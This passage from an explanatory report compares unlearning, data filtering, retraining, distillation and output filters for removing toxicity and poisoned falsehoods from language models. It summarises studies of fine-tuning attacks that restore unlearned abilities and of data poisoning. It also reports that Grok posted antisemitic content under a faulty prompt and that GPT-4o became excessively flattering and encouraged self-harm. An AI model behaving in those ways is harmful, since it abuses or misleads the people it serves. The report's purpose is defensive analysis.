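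PARS had the lowest score after relearning, but its lead is smaller than the paper claims. The paper reports that PARS reduced verbatim copying by 61 per cent and correct answers about the news by 19 per cent relative to SAM, but its own figures give reductions of 35 per cent (from 41.3 to 26.8) and 10 per cent (from 50.1 to 45.3). On the invented biographies, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning. Training against probes seems to help with memorised text, but its benefit for separate facts is doubtful.

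Sepahvand and colleagues partly undid REPO's reduction in toxicity with ten toxic examples. Telling how much of that was recovery and how much was new learning requires a model that never learned to be abusive. The pair of small models, trained with and without abusive text, would provide that comparison here too. If the unlearned model becomes abusive after ten examples and the one trained on clean text needs a thousand, unlearning has left most of the ability in place.

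### When suppression may be enough

Removal is a stricter goal than many developers need. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that information is hard enough to access. Someone using a chatbot on a website can't change its weights, so an ability that only further training could restore is no danger to them. If the model almost never insults anyone in realistic use, the toxic vectors in its layers do no harm.

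Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, match the goal of unlearning to what users can do. They distinguish suppressing the behaviour, weakening its internal traces, and true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a retrained model. In their view, suppression is enough against casual users who can only send prompts, but not against people who search systematically for a way round it. They consider true forgetting necessary for dangerous knowledge and backdoors, and conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

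Their requirement for backdoors seems too strict for a hosted model. Anyone who knows the trigger can type it, but reliable suppression would keep the model from responding to it. The requirement makes more sense for a model that others can download and train further.

Developers can't easily know whether suppression is reliable. Determined attackers have often recovered material from models that passed ordinary unlearning tests. Deeb and Roger point out that developers tend to overestimate how well a model will resist such attempts because they can't try every possible prompt, and that a model without the information would resist even the prompts they missed.

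The weights of a closed model can also change. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a public service, and Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo this way. The developer may also restore the old behaviour by accident when it trains the model again for an unrelated purpose. For a hosted chatbot that nobody outside the company can train, suppression that survives broad testing seems a reasonable standard for abusive output. The developer of a model with public weights should assume somebody will fine-tune it, and should not describe a capability as removed without a relearning test.

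### A short acceptance checklist

1. State whether the aim is suppression or removal, and who will be able to fine-tune the model.
2. Test prompts from a different source than the forget set, in several styles and in every language the product supports. Take many answers to each prompt, and have people read a sample to catch blanks, nonsense and needless refusals.
3. Compare the results with the original model and, where possible, with a model that never learned the behaviour. For poisoned data, measure the effect of the attack itself.
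4. Repeat the output tests on every compressed version that users are likely to run, next to the compressed original.
5. If the aim is removal, train new probes on the finished model at several layers, and run the same probes on a model that never learned the material. Check whether changing what they find also changes the output.
6. If the aim is removal, or if anybody will train the model further, run a relearning test. For facts, train on one group and ask about an independent one. For abuse, give the same training to a model that never learned it and compare how many examples each needs.
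7. Set the pass marks before running the tests, and claim removal only if the unlearned model relearns about as slowly as the one that never learned the behaviour.

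## Choosing between unlearning, filtering, retraining and output controls

When a live model insults people or repeats a dangerous falsehood, its operator has to stop the harm first and then repair the cause. Unlearning is rarely suitable for stopping the harm, because it takes time to run and more time to test. Its value for repairing the cause depends on where the fault comes from, whether anyone can identify the training data behind it, and who can change the model's weights.

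### The order of the decision

1. Limit the damage, if possible within hours. The operator can switch the feature off, go back to an earlier version or block bad answers with a filter.
2. Find out whether the cause lies in the weights, in the system prompt (the instructions that the operator's software places before every conversation) or in the pages the system retrieves. A fault outside the weights needs a repair outside the weights.
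3. If the cause is in the weights, find out whether the responsible data is known. If it is, the developer can retrain without it or use it as a forget set. If not, the developer can only collect bad answers and train against them.
4. Establish who can alter the weights. If only the developer can, reliable suppression may be enough. If anybody can download the model, the repair has to survive further training.

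Step 2 requires a controlled comparison. For example, an operator might replay 1,000 logged prompts and get 60 abusive answers from the live system. If the same weights give 4 with last month's system prompt, and 57 with the new prompt but no web search, the new prompt is the main cause. If about 60 abusive answers remain with the old prompt and no search, the weights are the more likely cause, and running an earlier version of the model will show whether the latest training introduced the fault.

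Causes can also combine. A model may produce abusive text only when it receives both a careless instruction and a hostile web page, so the operator should test the changes together as well as one at a time. The operator should also run each prompt several times.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Developers need to find the cause of harmful outputs before they choose a remedy, as the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

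xAI first tried to contain Grok's output. It announced that day that it was removing posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok published it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

xAI explained the incident late on Friday, 11 July. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, it blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and said this cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had introduced outdated code that made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that one of the unintended instructions described the bot as "not afraid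 to offend people who are politically correct". The fault lasted 16 hours, and xAI removed the code and overhauled the system, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

If this explanation is right, unlearning would have left the cause in place, because the software would still have given the model the same instructions and the same extremist posts to imitate. Removing the code stopped both and took no training.

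However, the weights probably contributed too. An instruction can only bring out something the model is able to write, and a different model might not have followed this one. Musk himself called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which describes something a model learns in training. Czopek also reports that Grok's training and the material it collects likely played a part. xAI could have trained the model to resist such instructions, which might have made the next mistake in the code less harmful, but this would have been a poor substitute for correcting the code. The explanation also comes from xAI itself, and outsiders cannot replay the posts without access to the system.

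### Comparing the options

The table gives rough times for a developer who already has the necessary data and software.

| Option | Time before it helps | Main cost | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the prompt or retrieval | Minutes to hours | Engineers' time | Faults that arise there | Until somebody changes it again |
| Output classifier | Hours to days | A check on every answer; harmless answers blocked | Anything the classifier recognises, whatever the cause | As long as the operator runs it |
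| Refusal training | Days | Examples, fine-tuning and tests | Requests like those in the training set | Further training can quickly undo it |
| Unlearning | Days | Forget and retain sets, fine-tuning and tests | Behaviour that the forget set represents | Further training can often undo it |
| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | Days to months | Repeating all training since the checkpoint | The influence of the data left out | Lasting, if nobody has missed any of the data |
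| Distillation after unlearning | Weeks to months | Up to most of the cost of retraining | Behaviour the unlearned model no longer shows | Close to retraining in small models |
| Filtering before pretraining | Not until the next model | A cheap filter, then a whole new model | Subjects that a filter can recognise | High for dangerous knowledge, doubtful for toxicity |

Output classifiers are the only option here that works when the cause of a harmful output is unknown, so they suit the first hours after the problem is found. They also cover falsehoods from retrieved pages if they can detect them, though a wrong dose is much harder to detect than a slur.

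How much work retraining takes depends mostly on when the bad data was added. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting of academic experts and data-protection regulators at which the experts recommended saving a checkpoint before adding new data. If a developer trains on 500 billion tokens and then on 50 billion more, and all the bad data is in the second part, restarting from the checkpoint repeats only 9 per cent of the work. If the bad documents are scattered through the whole run, the last clean checkpoint may be close to the beginning. The developer also has to repeat any later instruction and safety training, and any poison that nobody has found will cause the same fault in the new model.

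A developer might also collect deletion requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining. The experts cautioned that removing a lot of data can make the whole model worse, and that companies may retrain from scratch less often as their models mature, preferring to update an existing one. Developers also can't wait several months to fix a dangerous fault.

### Filtering before pretraining

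Filtering training data cannot repair a model already in use, but an operator planning the next one has to decide what to leave out. The best evidence that the effects of filtering can last comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

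The more selective filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a list of suspicious words and keeps any document with fewer than two, which was about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, including many harmless ones.

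The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. More importantly, filtering held up against attempts to teach the models the missing subject for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards applied after training could withstand. Training on harmless Wikipedia text also left the filtered models unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text much as representation misdirection does.

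This resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since somebody who can run 100 steps can usually run more. They expect good training data on dangerous subjects to be harder to obtain than computing time. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. In a test with 1,000 questions, the models answered well when given a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with a supplied text.

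The result concerns dangerous knowledge, not abuse. The same researchers also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. A model trained without the details of a laboratory procedure can't easily produce them, but it can still form an insult from ordinary words. The hypothesis fits the existing results well.

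Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach a similar view from a wider range of studies. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or narrower scientific subjects does not. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The effectiveness of filtering therefore seems to depend on the details of the filter.

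Planted falsehoods fit neither kind of case. A false article about a drug uses the same words as an accurate one, so a filter that selects by subject would remove both. A model trained on the remaining data would learn less about the drug and might make up an answer or repeat a false one from a retrieved page. To remove only the falsehood, a filter has to distinguish true documents from false ones.

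### When toxic training text helps

Filtering toxic text out of the training data may even make a model's toxicity harder to reduce later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. They then tried several methods of reducing toxicity on each version.

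The four methods were an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering, which shifts some of the model's activations away from a toxic direction as it writes. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

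| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean / 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean / 10% toxic | Loss, clean / 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
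| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO and steering.

Li and colleagues explain this by how the model represents toxicity. A model stores many features as directions in its activations, and it has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, they measure its entanglement as

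$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

A value of 0 means the feature is perpendicular to all the others. At 0.5, its direction is 60 degrees from that of another feature, so a shift of 1 along it also moves the other feature by 0.5. In a small artificial model, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. The 4chan posts may likewise give toxicity a more separate direction, which a developer can suppress with less damage. Probes for toxicity were slightly but significantly more accurate on the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan posts than on the clean one, which supports this explanation.

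The advantage shrinks when the damage is taken into account. Strong steering of the toxic-trained model raised its loss to 3.23, increasing perplexity from about 14 to 25. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one gave nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At that loss, the toxic-trained model still did far better on ToxiGen, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The clearest gains therefore come from DPO and weak steering.

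The researchers call their answer on filtering "definitive", which is too strong. Their models were small and were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they measured toxicity with Perspective API. They also chose the figure of 10 per cent because steering worked best at that level on one of the two tests in the table. They say developers should find the right proportion by experiment.

The study is a good reason to keep some abusive text in the training data of a hosted model. Such text also helps the model recognise abuse, which a moderator needs. The benefit is less certain for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it can leave out the steering, and the version trained on 4chan is then the more toxic of the two. The study does not include a relearning test, so it is unclear how long the improvement from DPO would last.

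### Distillation after unlearning

A developer who can't filter the original data may still get close to the durability of a retrained model by copying the unlearned model's behaviour into new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities.

They first showed that a model can produce the right outputs while its weights still hold most of what it needs for an ability it was meant to unlearn. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly on text in both languages. With a little Korean training, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random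 weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

A developer normally doesn't have an English-only teacher, so the practical version uses a model that has unlearned the unwanted ability. The developer then trains a new student on that model's outputs, which no longer show the ability, so the student has little chance to acquire it. In most of the tests, relearning was much slower than after unlearning alone, and sometimes almost as slow as for a model trained on filtered data.

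Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\mathrm{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise value of 0.2, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student has recovered at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retained tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger $\alpha$ makes the result more durable but the repair longer.

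At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The saving in computation may be smaller than this, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and each step of distillation also has to run the teacher model. A developer with good labels for the whole training set might as well retrain. UNDO is more attractive when nobody can label that much text, or when the developer was going to distil the model anyway to make a cheaper version.

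These results come from models with 100 and 300 million parameters that were made to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. In a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, with questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks, UNDO again slowed relearning. But it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and damage. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, since they used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data.

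They did not test abuse or planted falsehoods. The method's success depends on the teacher, because the student also copies the teacher's remaining faults. If an unlearned model still repeats a false claim when somebody rephrases the question, a student trained on it may learn to do so too. Toxicity poses a further problem because a student that learns normal English still learns most of the words and grammar it needs for an insult, so its output may be polite at first but not for long. Distillation therefore looks like a promising way to make successful unlearning last, but not a way to repair unlearning that has failed.

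### What deployed models use

The experts at the 2025 roundtable agreed that unlearning was mainly a research topic and that developers did not yet use it routinely. Most developers relied instead on filters that stop a system from showing unwanted material. Gray and Smith attribute this to cost, the difficulty of finding all the relevant data, and damage to the model's other abilities. Unlearning facts about bioweapons, for example, might weaken a model's grasp of general science or even its essay writing.

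Developers' own documents give a similar impression. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published two months after the antisemitic posts, describes measures that make the model refuse harmful requests and make those refusals harder to bypass. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data but don't give precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

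None of the developers' documents discussed here describes using unlearning against toxicity, invented answers or poisoned data in a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that nobody does so, because companies publish little about their training, the roundtable took place more than a year ago, and a developer might describe a similar procedure as safety training. Still, an operator who chooses unlearning for these faults has to rely on laboratory results, mostly from small models, and should allow more time for testing than a routine safety update needs.

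An IBM researcher proposes a modest role for unlearning that seems realistic. In an IBM article, she describes it as a way to "patch" a model when something goes wrong, while the company keeps other defences such as data filtering.

### A hosted chatbot that produces slurs

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a million answers a day, and 100 of them contain a slur aimed at somebody. Only the company can change the weights. It switches on a classifier that catches 95 per cent of these answers and wrongly blocks one harmless answer in a thousand. Each day the classifier misses five of the answers with slurs and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. That may be tolerable for a week, but it is worse as a permanent arrangement because the blocked answers will probably include many about racism or in minority dialects.

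Engineers then replay the logged prompts. If an older system prompt stops the slurs, they restore it and do no training. If the slurs began with last week's version of the model, they put the previous version back. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, after outside evaluation found that an April update had made the model excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm.

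If the earlier versions use slurs too, the problem is probably old and has too many sources to trace. Retraining without abusive text would be slow and might make the model worse at recognising abuse. The company should instead fine-tune the model on pairs of good and bad answers. The good answers should include acceptable uses of the same words, such as complaints that quote a slur.

Unlearning is worth trying if the model still produces too many slurs after preference training. Atil and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since preference training can reduce toxic behaviour while unlearning weakens the directions inside the model that promote it. A method such as REPO, which makes toxic and harmless text harder to tell apart inside the model, has better evidence than plain gradient ascent, though only on models of up to two billion parameters. The company should run the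 same tests on the unlearned model and the preference-trained one, and keep unlearning only if it does better. Because nobody outside the company can train the model, suppressing toxic output is enough if the suppression holds up in broad testing. The company can keep the classifier but raise its threshold, so that it blocks fewer harmless answers.

### An open-weight medical model with planted falsehoods

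Suppose a research group has fine-tuned a public base model with seven billion parameters on two billion tokens of medical text and released the result. Thousands of people have downloaded it, and a hospital has discovered that its outputs deny a dangerous interaction between two drugs.

An output filter won't solve this problem, because anyone who runs the model can remove the filter, and the group can't recall existing copies. The group should first withdraw the download and publish a warning identifying the false claim and the affected versions. Hospitals that use the model can block answers about the two drugs or send them to a pharmacist until a new version is ready.

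The group then asks the question repeatedly with retrieval switched off. If the false answer disappears, the group needs to correct its document collection and can leave the weights alone. If the false answer remains, the group asks the base model the same question. Suppose the base model answers correctly, and a search of the medical text finds 300 articles that repeat the falsehood. The poison probably entered during fine-tuning, and the group still has the base model as a clean checkpoint.

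Retraining from that checkpoint is the best choice here because it repeats only the medical fine-tuning and removes the influence of every article the group has found, along with any related errors nobody has noticed. Before starting, the group should look for more articles from the same sources and for differently worded versions of the claim. It should also keep the accurate articles on the two drugs, since without them the model may guess when asked about either drug.

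The decision is harder if the base model gives the false answer too. Its developer may have the pretraining data, but the research group probably doesn't. Switching to another base model is safer if a good one exists. Otherwise the group can apply negative preference optimisation to many wordings of the false claim, with accurate medical text as the retain set. This method restored true answers well in experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, but those falsehoods came from recent fine-tuning. Shankar and colleagues consider poisoned associations the most resistant to methods of this kind.

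Hospitals are likely to fine-tune the model on their own records, so the repaired version has to pass a relearning test as well as direct questions about the drugs. If the model fails, the group could try distilling it into a partly reset copy, as long as the group can pay for a long training run and accept the loss of some general ability. Otherwise, it should keep the model withdrawn, because a warning on the download page will not reach everyone who gets a copy from somewhere else.
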